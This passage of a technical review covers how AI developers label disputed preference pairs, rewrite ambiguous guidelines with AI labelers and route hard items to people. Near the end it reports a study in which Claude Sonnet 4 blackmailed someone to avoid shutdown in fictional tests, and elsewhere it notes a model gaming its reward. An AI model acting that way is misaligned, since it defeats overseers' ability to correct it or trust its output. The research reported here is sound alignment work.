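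These findings may not transfer directly to preference data, because the experiments with stored precedents used single posts, comments or requests. A precedent for a comparison has to resemble the new item in both the prompt and the difference between the two answers. Close matches will therefore be rarer, and a project would need more stored precedents to get the same benefit.

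## Can AI models label hard cases or repair the guideline?

Applying the guideline to disputed pairs, finding what caused each dispute and rewriting unclear rules all take staff time, so a developer may want to hand some of this work to language models. A model that does one of these jobs well won't necessarily do the others well. For example, it may rewrite a rule so that every AI labeler applies it the same way, but not the way the staff intended.

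### Applying a guideline written for people

In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a guideline that medical experts had followed when they marked disease names in 793 research abstracts. The model had to find the same names and sort them into four categories: specific diseases, classes of disease such as "cancer", modifiers such as "breast cancer" in "breast cancer families", and composite mentions that name several diseases.

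The process was a loop with three phases:

1. **Annotation:** GPT-4o labels five sample abstracts.
2. **Evaluation:** A program compares its labels with the gold labels and lists the differences.
3. **Moderation:** If the score is below 0.8, GPT-4o writes a report on the causes of the differences and revises the guideline. Then the loop repeats.

In another version, a human expert used the model's report to revise the guideline by hand.

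The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are correct) with recall (the share of gold labels it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| What GPT-4o received | All names | Specific diseases | Modifiers | Composite mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short prompt | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| The original guideline | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
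| The guideline as revised by GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| The guideline as revised by the expert | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The overall score rose at every step, but the score for composite mentions, a rare category, fell from 0.42 to 0.07 after the original guideline was revised. A team that checked only the overall score would have missed this drop. The test probably contained only about 20 composite mentions, since every recall figure for them is a multiple of 0.05.

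Some of GPT-4o's errors came from labeling conventions it had no way to infer. "APC" can refer to a gene or to the disease it causes, and the experts who made the gold labels marked it as a disease because they followed a particular medical vocabulary. Kim and colleagues think experts would probably label such terms as genes today.

A follow-up, *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026), tested newer models and a more careful way of revising the guideline. Each model revised the guideline using ten documents, then was scored on its labels for 100 others. In each round of revision, the model took the most common type of discrepancy, compared it with similar cases it got right, and added one general rule to the guideline, with an explicit exception. The team discarded any revision that didn't improve the score.

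| Dataset | Model | Short prompt | Human guideline | Revised guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease names | GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Diseases and chemicals | GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Most of the improvement came from the human-written guideline. Revision typically added only 0.01 to 0.03, including on a third dataset. Only Gemini's gains were statistically significant on all three datasets.

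Revisions also had side effects. One new rule required GPT-5 to label conditions that appear in lists of a patient's features. In the ten development documents, this reduced one type of missed label from seven to one but produced a false label in a sentence about a disorder "characterized by copper accumulation". Kim, Kim and Aizawa warn that revisions can cause new errors on items the model used to get right (regressions), and that no standard procedure exists for checking a guideline's quality. A simple precaution is to compare scores for each category before and after every revision, with enough examples of the rare categories.

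Both studies used models well behind today's best, so current AI labelers would probably score higher. A more lasting limitation is that both loops need gold labels, which many preference judgments lack. In the grandmother conversation, the loop would have nothing to compare the model's choice with until staff had ruled on the case.

### Rewriting a rule until its readers agree

A project without gold labels can still measure whether different readers apply a rule the same way. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* does this with methods borrowed from law. A panel of "reasonable interpreters" judges whether a chatbot's answer complies with a rule. To count as reasonable, an interpretation must rely on the rule's text, have a logical basis and contain no contradictions. In the experiments, the interpreters were all language models.

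The paper measures their disagreement as entropy:

H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of interpreters that rate the answer as compliant. Entropy is 0 when they are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. If one of twelve disagrees with the rest, entropy is 0.41.

The team adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models and applied them to real chatbot conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one of five models dissented in more than half of the conversations. The most disputed rule required an answer to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment, and the models disagreed in 94% of cases. The disagreement is understandable, because the rule doesn't make clear whether an answer to a request for a pasta recipe breaks it by never mentioning equality.

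The first remedy is to leave the rule unchanged and give every model an instruction for interpreting it. The team wrote twelve instructions based on canons, the principles that judges use to interpret statutes. Under the "narrow" instruction, for example, the model should follow the ordinary meaning of the words, and under the "broad" one, the rule's purpose. The team tested the instructions on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that had caused the most disagreement.

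| What the rule requires | Entropy with no instruction | Lowest entropy with an instruction | Highest entropy with an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Desiring only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Preferring human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Making few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Showing caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

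Instructions usually helped, but no single one was best for every rule. The instruction to treat anything a rule doesn't list as deliberately left out worked best for the rules on equality and human control, but was the least helpful for the rule on assumptions. Instructions can also create disagreement where there was none. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one of the twelve instructions removed more disagreement than it added, by the paper's measure of net effect.

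The second remedy is to rewrite the rule. One model judged each answer under twelve different instructions to simulate twelve readers. A smaller model then proposed new wordings, and the team compared two ways of improving them. In the first, the smaller model wrote ten versions per round, and the team kept the one with the lowest entropy on a set of difficult conversations. In the second, the team trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, with 80% of the reward for consistent verdicts and 20% for staying close to the original wording.

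The best rewrites nearly eliminated disagreement on the 5,000 test conversations:

| Original rule, shortened | Rewritten rule, shortened | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy and property | Don't infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
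| Minimize threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Seven people checked whether the rewrites had substantially changed the rules' meaning. For all five rewrites in the table, most said no. But the first method failed this check on four of the five rules. In the worst case, it replaced the rule about long-term risks with a requirement for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Labelers can easily agree on whether an answer contains a song, but that has almost nothing to do with risks to humanity. According to the paper, the first method sometimes tailored rules to particular examples.

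Even an approved rewrite can change what a rule requires. The original rule on torture calls for active opposition, while the new version only forbids support. A pasta recipe clearly satisfies the new version but arguably not the old one. Part of the fall in entropy may therefore come from the rule requiring less rather than from clearer wording. The rule's writers might have wanted the new version all along, but entropy doesn't measure that, and the paper acknowledges that its method doesn't guarantee a match with their intent.

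### Do more consistent models agree more with people?

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether making AI judges agree more with each other also brings them closer to human judgments. Five models from three companies scored news summaries, medical conversations and casual dialogue. Han and Kim split each scoring guideline into clauses and found the ones on which the models disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those clauses without seeing any human labels. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

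The results for news summaries were:

| Guideline | Agreement among models (Krippendorff's alpha) | Agreement with experts (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Most disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses made the models agree more with each other, but not detectably more with the experts. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved by the study's criteria. The results are too uncertain to rule out a small gain or loss in agreement with people.

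The model that rewrites a disputed clause can identify two readings but can't determine which one people intended. Suppose the invented company's AI labelers disagree about whether telling a runner how much coffee to drink counts as medical advice. An editing model could settle this by counting any figure about health as medical advice. The AI labelers would then agree with each other, but their labels would contradict the staff's ruling. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

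### Finding the gaps

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a method that keeps people in this role. Policy experts write a policy and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 then uses the policy to label the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its label, look for ambiguity in the policy, and clarify the wording. They repeat the process until they are satisfied. OpenAI said this cut policy development from months to hours.

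In this method, the model applies the policy literally, which reveals what the experts forgot to write down. Because the experts' labels show the intended reading, a revision is less likely to make labels consistent but wrong. But the method finds only gaps that the chosen examples expose, and it misses those where GPT-4 makes the same unwritten assumption as the experts.

Later work uses disagreement among models to choose which examples people examine. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labeled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 models label the same texts. They recommend that researchers first label a small random sample by hand, then review the texts on which the models disagree and revise the guideline until clearer wording no longer helps.

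The researchers tested a revised guideline on one task, judging whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Adding clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases raised agreement among the three researchers from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64. This probably overstates the benefit, because they wrote the new guideline themselves and applied it to texts they had already labeled. But most of the recent models also agreed more with the researchers afterward. Two of the smaller models got worse, perhaps because the longer guideline was harder for them to apply.

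A developer might instead simply ask a model which rules are unclear. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, found that such direct ratings failed on rules designed to sound clearer or vaguer than they really were. Their alternative is to have a varied group of raters apply the rule to realistic cases. Each rater says whether the rule permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. A rater who thinks a case is permitted scores 1, one who thinks it is prohibited scores 0, and one who answers no to both questions scores 0.5. The disagreement score for a case is:

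d = 4 × x̄ × (1 − x̄)

Here x̄ is the raters' average. A rule's ambiguity is the average of d over all the cases.

The two questions help because measuring disagreement alone can miss a case the guideline doesn't cover. Dong and colleagues give the example of a school rule that students cannot use AI for their homework, and a student who uses AI to quiz herself. The rule neither prohibits nor clearly permits this. If every rater answers no to both questions, they agree completely, yet d is 1, the highest possible score.

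Language models can simulate the raters and write the test cases. The team compared these simulated scores with human scores in only one policy area, where the two were substantially correlated. This suggests that the hypothetical company should test "Reject medical advice" on many awkward prompts instead of asking a model whether the rule sounds clear.

### Is a model uncertain where the guideline is unclear?

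Many ways of dividing work between AI labelers and people assume so. How well the assumption holds depends on how a project measures uncertainty.

Disagreement among several models is the best-supported sign that a text is hard to label. Nakamura and colleagues calculated the chance that two randomly chosen models would label a text differently. In the tasks where the researchers agreed relatively well, this chance averaged 7.5% for texts they labeled unanimously and 25% for texts they disagreed on. The pattern was similar in the harder tasks. But 25% is roughly what an 11-to-2 split among the 13 models would produce, so most of the models still agreed on a typical text that divided the researchers.

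*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found a similar pattern when models could answer "hard to say". The models were less certain about questions on which three human annotators disagreed. Evidence from other tasks is less encouraging. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports that models can identify the same emotions as people without matching people's uncertainty, and cites earlier research in which models generally struggled to predict human disagreement.

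A model's stated confidence is a much worse guide. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) had a model predict rolls of three-sided dice from written descriptions. When a description contained no useful information, the model's stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100. When the description revealed only that the die was weighted, confidence fell to 0.4. The model's error was almost the same in both cases.

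Asking one model the same question repeatedly can also mislead. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never changed its scores between runs, even on tasks where the five models often disagreed. The researchers had set it to vary its output as little as possible, so we can learn little about the guideline from its consistency.

Disagreement can also come from a simple mistake by the model. In one of Han and Kim's preliminary checks, an answer was supposed to fail if it asked the user a follow-up question. Haiku correctly explained that the answer asked such questions and should fail, but its verdict was a pass. Han and Kim blame the rule's negative wording. Whatever the cause, someone should read the explanation before rewriting the guideline, since a clearer output format might be enough.

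None of these studies tests the assumption on preference comparisons. The invented company could do so by having several AI labelers judge the 500 pairs affected by its coffee rule under both the old and the new guideline. If the assumption holds, the labelers should disagree often under the old guideline and much less under the new one. If they already agree under the old one, looking for disagreement among them would not have helped find the gap.

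### Which items should go to people?

Routing means choosing who labels each item. The simplest method sends an item to a person when the AI labeler's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. A better method bases the choice on how much a person's label is predicted to reduce error.

Suppose a company can afford one more human label and must choose which of two response pairs gets it. On the first pair, the AI labeler has a 45% chance of error and a person has a 40% chance. On the second, the chances are 30% and 5%. Routing by uncertainty would send the person the first pair, where they reduce the chance of error by only 5 percentage points, while routing by benefit would send them the second, where they reduce it by 25 points.

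Another model may be cheaper than a person. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends a comparison to a stronger AI judge when the reward model is uncertain about it. The reward model was more uncertain on unfamiliar kinds of data, so this routing probably catches rare cases as well as edge cases. A stronger judge may have more knowledge of a rare topic, but it can't determine how staff would rule on a question they haven't considered. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), designed for labeling in e-commerce, uses a model's direct answer where that should be reliable, adds reasoning where that is likely to help, and sends the item to a person when neither looks reliable.

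Lail separates two reasons why an AI labeler might be unsure how people would label an item:

total uncertainty = expected disagreement among people + ignorance of how people would divide

Suppose an AI labeler predicts a 50:50 split on two pairs. The first pair is a jokey and a heartfelt birthday message, and the prediction rests on evidence worth 50 human labels, evenly divided. The second is two answers about a rare illness, for which the labeler has no labels and treats every possible split as equally likely. Total uncertainty is 1 bit for both pairs, but the part due to lack of evidence is about 0.01 bits for the birthday messages and 0.28 bits for the illness answers. Another label on the illness pair would therefore provide about twenty times as much information.

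Lail tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people. With a budget to send 10% of items to people, choosing by ignorance removed 15.0 units of prediction error, compared with 8.2 when choosing by total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3. The more complicated method had little chance to do better on this data because the model was about equally unfamiliar with every item.

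Lail concludes that experts should label the items on which the AI judge lacks information, not those on which people disagree. Nakamura and colleagues recommend sending people the texts that divide the models. The two recommendations serve different purposes. More labels on the birthday messages would barely improve the AI labeler, since it already predicts that people will split evenly. But if the company wants a consistent tone, staff need to see that pair and rule on it. A project could therefore keep two queues, sending unfamiliar items to labelers or experts and contested ones to the staff who can change the guideline.

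## What do models learn from the labels on hard cases?

Many contested pairs of answers probably never get a ruling that gives them one agreed label, so they enter the training data with whatever labels annotators chose. What the model learns from them depends partly on how the developer combines those labels.

### What a split vote does to the reward

Suppose four labelers compare the answers in the grandmother conversation, and three prefer the one that stays in character. If the developer keeps all four labels, the loss for this pair is:

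loss = −3 log sigmoid(g) − log sigmoid(−g)

Here g is the reward gap, the in-character answer's reward minus the other answer's. The slope of the loss is 4 × sigmoid(g) − 3, which is zero when sigmoid(g) is 3/4, at a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. Training widens the gap when it is below 1.10 and, because of the dissenting label, narrows it when it is above. With two votes on each side, the best-fitting gap is ln 1, which is zero.

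A majority vote turns the four labels into one, so training keeps increasing the gap, as in the earlier 60:40 example. In practice the gap stays finite because training stops and the reward model also has to fit many other pairs, but the dissenting labeler no longer has any effect on the gap.

If the developer drops the pair, there is no best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores. The reward model will still score such answers, based on what it learned from other pairs. If longer answers usually won in those pairs, it may favor the longer answer here, which suggests calling a friend. Keeping the pair as a tie would have taught the model that the gap should be zero.

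Dropping disputed pairs can also make a reward model favor one response more strongly. Suppose three labelers independently judge each of many pairs like this one, and 75% of all labelers would prefer the response that stays in character.

| What the developer does | Pairs kept | Kept labels that favor staying in character | Best-fitting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every label | 100% | 75% | 1.10 |
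| Takes a majority vote | 100% | 84% | 1.69 |
| Keeps only unanimous pairs | 44% | 96% | 3.30 |

Keeping only unanimous pairs triples the gap here, even though it seems cautious. The filter removes most of the votes from the quarter of labelers who disagree, because they are rarely unanimous.

### How a small gap becomes a firm habit

Even a reward model that matches the votes won't necessarily produce a language model that does. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give a formula for the ideal result of direct preference optimization:

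new odds = old odds × (q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

The odds are the model's probability of writing answer A divided by its probability of writing answer B, q is the share of people who prefer A, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When people are evenly split between A and B, the odds stay the same as in the starting model.

Suppose the model starts out equally likely to write either answer, and 60% of people prefer staying in character. If β is 1, the trained model stays in character 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, which Chen and colleagues use in one experiment, the odds rise to 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and the model stays in character about 98% of the time. Real training doesn't match this ideal exactly, but a modest majority preference can still produce near-uniform behavior.

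Supervised fine-tuning works differently, because the model learns to imitate the mix of demonstrations. If 60 of 100 labelers write answers that stay in character, the model will tend to stay in character about 60% of the time. That preserves the range of opinion, but a company that wants one policy on the question would get an inconsistent chatbot.

### Is it better to leave hard pairs out?

Developers often train only on pairs where one answer is clearly preferred. Meta trained its Llama 3 models (2024) only on pairs where one answer was labeled "better" or "significantly better", according to Chen and colleagues.

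*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset with filters like HelpSteer3's. One filter removed 10% of tasks because their judgments were widely spread, and another removed 22% of samples because their average judgments were near zero. Filtering raised the weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.878.

It is less clear whether excluding hard pairs helps the model, partly because studies define a hard pair differently. None of the training studies below sorts items by whether a guideline settles the correct label, so we can only infer how their results apply to edge cases.

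In their translation experiments, Chen and colleagues had a model write 32 translations of each sentence, then picked the two with the closest scores on an automatic measure and labeled the slightly higher one as the winner. Adding these near-ties to the training data made direct preference optimization perform worse. Two modified versions of the method that could treat the pairs as ties avoided this drop in performance. Near-ties seem to hurt mainly when the training method treats them as clear wins.

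In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested a loss that accepts any value from 0 to 1 as a label, with 0.5 for a tie. They held the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. With 25% ties, accuracy on data similar to the training data rose by about one percentage point for both models. On a separate benchmark, the effect of adding ties was small and inconsistent. When every pair was a tie, the reward models collapsed, because giving every answer the same reward fits such data perfectly. The labels came from another reward model, not from people.

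The same paper suggests telling labelers that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that answer. One such label would then train the reward model toward a gap of 1.10, as three votes out of four would. But labelers would have to estimate public opinion, and the sarcasm experiment suggests they do this badly.

The strongest evidence for leaving hard pairs out comes from Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They trained models on half of a dataset and measured how badly those models predicted the labels in the other half. Removing the pairs whose labels the models predicted worst raised win rates on a chatbot benchmark by 9–16% over ordinary direct preference optimization.

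To check whether those pairs were simply mislabeled, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40%. This didn't help, so they concluded that label errors weren't the main cause. But the test can't rule out arbitrary labels, because reversing a label chosen by coin flip just gives another random label. The best share of data to keep also rose with model size, from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. Some of the pairs were therefore hard because the model was small, and today's much larger models could presumably use more of them.

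*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding such pairs. It uses the ordinary preference loss for easy pairs but trains the model only to imitate the chosen answer in difficult ones. This seems sensible when both answers are good, since the model no longer learns to avoid the rejected one. It is less suitable when staff have ruled that the rejected answer breaks a policy.

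The closest evidence on conflict cases comes from *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025), which combines preferences about separate aspects of an answer. As conflicts between the aspects became more common, training on all the data worked much worse, while careful data selection limited the decline. But selecting data doesn't establish which aspect should take priority. If the invented company drops every pair where safety and length conflict, its chatbot won't learn when to add a warning about bleach.

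Another study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), found an advantage in keeping disagreement when it trained models on the same ratings combined in different ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote did, and training only on unanimous items helped least. But raters disagreed on 85.3% of the items, so few unanimous ones remained, and keeping every rating produced about three times as many training examples as majority voting. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of keeping disagreement from the effect of having more data.

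### Why labelers disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of these splits. It examines individual votes in two datasets built mainly from real users' requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four labelers, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each judged by three to five.

Labelers' preferences diverged in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. A pair counted as diverging if labelers disagreed about which answer was better, unless all the votes were ties or slight preferences. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one labeler who strongly preferred it.

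NVIDIA's first release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, so reward models trained on it were trained without many of the hardest items. Zhang and colleagues could study these samples only because the dataset's creators supplied the missing labels. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) adds that the release gave only average scores, and recommends publishing each labeler's judgments.

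The team read samples of diverging pairs and found ten causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Cause | What labelers disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing was better | 14% | 22% |
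| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a safety concern justified holding back | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to say that the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which way of refusing was better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether an answer had mistakes, or how much they mattered | 14% | 24% |

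These percentages are rough. The team developed the list on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, then three members classified 50 new pairs from each. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

Underspecified prompts and disputes about refusals look most like edge cases. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user tells the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer describes the server in the first person, while the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. Careful labelers can disagree in such cases unless the guideline covers how to choose between two reasonable readings.

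Many of the other splits come from different tastes in style, so disagreement is an imperfect sign of an edge case. If a guideline was supposed to settle how long answers should be, a dispute about length reveals a gap in it. But MultiPref asked labelers which answer they preferred, so two people who prefer different lengths have both followed the instruction. Adding a rule about length would only replace their tastes with the developer's.

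When annotators disagree because of errors, the example may not be an edge case. Agreement can also be misleading, because four people choosing at random between two answers will all agree on one pair in eight, on average.

### Can a reward model tell a dispute from a tie?

Zhang and colleagues next trained reward models on the two datasets and tested them on 500 new pairs from each. One type predicts the 1-to-5 helpfulness score of each answer. When they trained it on HelpSteer2's combined labels, the average gap between the two predicted scores was:

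| Kind of pair | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Labelers agreed on a winner | 1.57 |
| Labelers diverged | 1.22 |
| Labelers diverged, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| Most labelers called a tie | 0.86 |

The paper describes the reward gaps on disputed pairs as similar to those on agreed ones. That slightly overstates the similarity for this model, but the gap was larger when people disagreed strongly, when it should have been smaller. Training a language model on these rewards would push it substantially toward one side of an argument that people hadn't settled.

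Keeping every label should help, according to the arithmetic above. It did make the reward models less decisive on disputed pairs, but it had the same effect on pairs where annotators agreed. For MultiPref pairs with a clear winner, the average probability the models assigned to the winner fell from 79% to 67%.

A small gap between two answers' average scores can mean that labelers have no preference or that they strongly disagree. The gap is zero if everyone gives both answers a 3, but also if half the labelers give the first answer a 5 and the second a 1 while the other half do the opposite. A reward model that produces a single number for each answer can't distinguish these cases.

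A distributional reward model can identify divisive answers because it predicts a range of opinion for each answer instead of one number. Zhang and colleagues built one version that predicts an average and a variance, and another that predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5. The second version classifies an answer as divisive if it is likely to get both 1s and 5s.

AUROC measures how well each model identified disputed pairs. It is the chance that the model ranks a strongly disputed pair as more divisive than an agreed pair, so guessing scores 0.5. The single-number models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The best distributional model scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2, about 0.16 higher than standard reward models trained on the same data. The variance version picked preferred answers about as accurately as the standard models did.

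That improvement is modest. With a score of 0.648, the model still ranks the wrong pair as more divisive about one time in three. It could help a project choose which pairs to send to staff, but it wouldn't reliably separate edge cases from differences in taste, because the training labels don't separate them.

Another difficulty is that comparisons alone can't determine the variance of the rewards, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. If two answers have average rewards of 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, the first should win 76% of the time. Multiply all four numbers by ten and it still wins 76% of the time, so the comparisons fit both versions equally well. They solve this by adding two rough labels for each answer, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar.

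This raised the accuracy of reward models trained on MultiPref from 71.7% to as much as 82.1% on RewardBench, a standard test for such models. But the extra labels came from another reward model or from DeepSeek models, so some of the gain may come from the information those labels add about answer quality rather than from a better account of disagreement.

Fang and colleagues also compared vote shares with majority labels on the same pairs. Majority labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench with MultiPref (75.9% against 71.7%) but lower accuracy with HelpSteer3 (77.7% against 79.4%). The difference was clearer when they used the MultiPref reward models to train a language model. With majority labels, quality soon fell as the language model learned to get high rewards without writing better answers. Quality held up better with vote shares, but another reward model scored it, so this is indirect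 evidence of what people would think.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses several reward models instead of one. The goal is for the share of reward models that prefer an answer to match the share of people who do. If people split 60:40 in favor of staying in character, three out of five reward models would favor it too. The developer can train a language model on each reward model, then show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick one at random. This suits questions on which people legitimately differ, but if staff have already ruled on the case, it would preserve a disagreement that the ruling was meant to end.

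Even if a model learns the right policy for a hard case, a benchmark may penalize it. Zhang and colleagues used a distributional reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model as its judge. For 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the compliant answer every time. If a developer had chosen to have its model refuse such requests, the model's score would fall.

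### Random guesses and shared habits

A reward model can still learn which answer is better when some labelers guess on edge cases. If half the labels on some type of pair are random and the rest all favor answer A, then A wins 75% of the time. The reward model learns a gap of 1.10 in A's favor, which is smaller than it should be. A sincere three-to-one split would produce the same gap, so nobody can tell from the rewards alone whether labelers guessed or disagreed.

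In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with half its labels replaced at random still scored 0.757 on RewardBench and 0.629 on another benchmark. With entirely random labels, the scores were 0.532 and 0.452. Scores fell least on safety questions and more on difficult chat questions and reasoning.

Those experiments spread the random labels evenly, but real labelers guess more on some prompts than others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement. If labelers guess mostly on one type of edge case, the reward model may learn almost nothing about that type, while its overall benchmark score hardly changes.

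A habit shared by labelers is more dangerous than random guessing because its errors don't average out. If labelers who can't decide usually pick the longer answer, the reward model will learn that longer answers are better, and may apply this to pairs where the shorter answer is better under the guideline. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that training can't easily correct this because a bare label doesn't show which quality of the answer decided it, so the model has to infer the reason from similar examples.

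*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested how well models' scores track human scores when people disagree. For one Llama model, the rank correlation was 0.431 across 500 pairs but 0.250 on the 300 most disputed pairs. Average human scores are less reliable when people disagree, so they would be harder for any model to predict. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model had learned something wrong.

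### Do labeled hard cases generalize?

A ruling is much more useful if the model also applies it to cases that nobody labeled. The best recent evidence on whether models do this comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on fictional dilemmas, including one in which it could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model misbehaved in 22% of tests on average. The researchers then fine-tuned it on different sets of AI-written examples.

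| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on cases like those in the test improved results on the test but not on separate, broader audits. The advice examples looked much less like the test, yet they worked as well as a set 28 times larger, and the model trained on them did best on the broader audit. Answer quality mattered a great deal. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

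Kutasov and colleagues tried using a reward model to select good examples, but the results were worse than with a language model as the judge. They believe the reward model was bad at recognizing good behavior in these dilemmas. At the time, almost all of Anthropic's harmlessness training data consisted of ordinary chats, so the dilemmas were rare cases for the reward model.

The blackmail scenarios weren't really edge cases, because Anthropic's principles leave little doubt that blackmail is wrong. The advice examples come closer because they involve ethically ambiguous situations. The study also used demonstrations rather than comparisons. It therefore doesn't show directly that labeled edge cases generalize in the same way, though that is a reasonable inference. If they do, the invented company's chatbot would probably learn less from a hundred near-copies of the grandmother conversation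 than from a varied set of conversations whose answers show why the user's situation matters.

Including reasons in training data doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues trained one version of their NVIDIA reward model to write out labelers' justifications before choosing an answer, and another to give only the choice. The version with justifications scored lower on RewardBench overall (88.1 against 90.0). It did better on difficult chat questions (82.2 against 80.0) but worse on reasoning (84.9 against 90.9). Labelers wrote those justifications to explain a choice between two answers, whereas in Anthropic's data the reasoning was part of the behavior the model learned to imitate.

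A company could test generalization on its own edge cases by leaving one type out of training. For example, it could train a chatbot on the relabeled coffee comparisons except those involving pregnant users, then check whether the chatbot declines to give those users a figure. If the chatbot declines only after training on pregnancy examples, it has learned a list of exceptions rather than the reason behind them.
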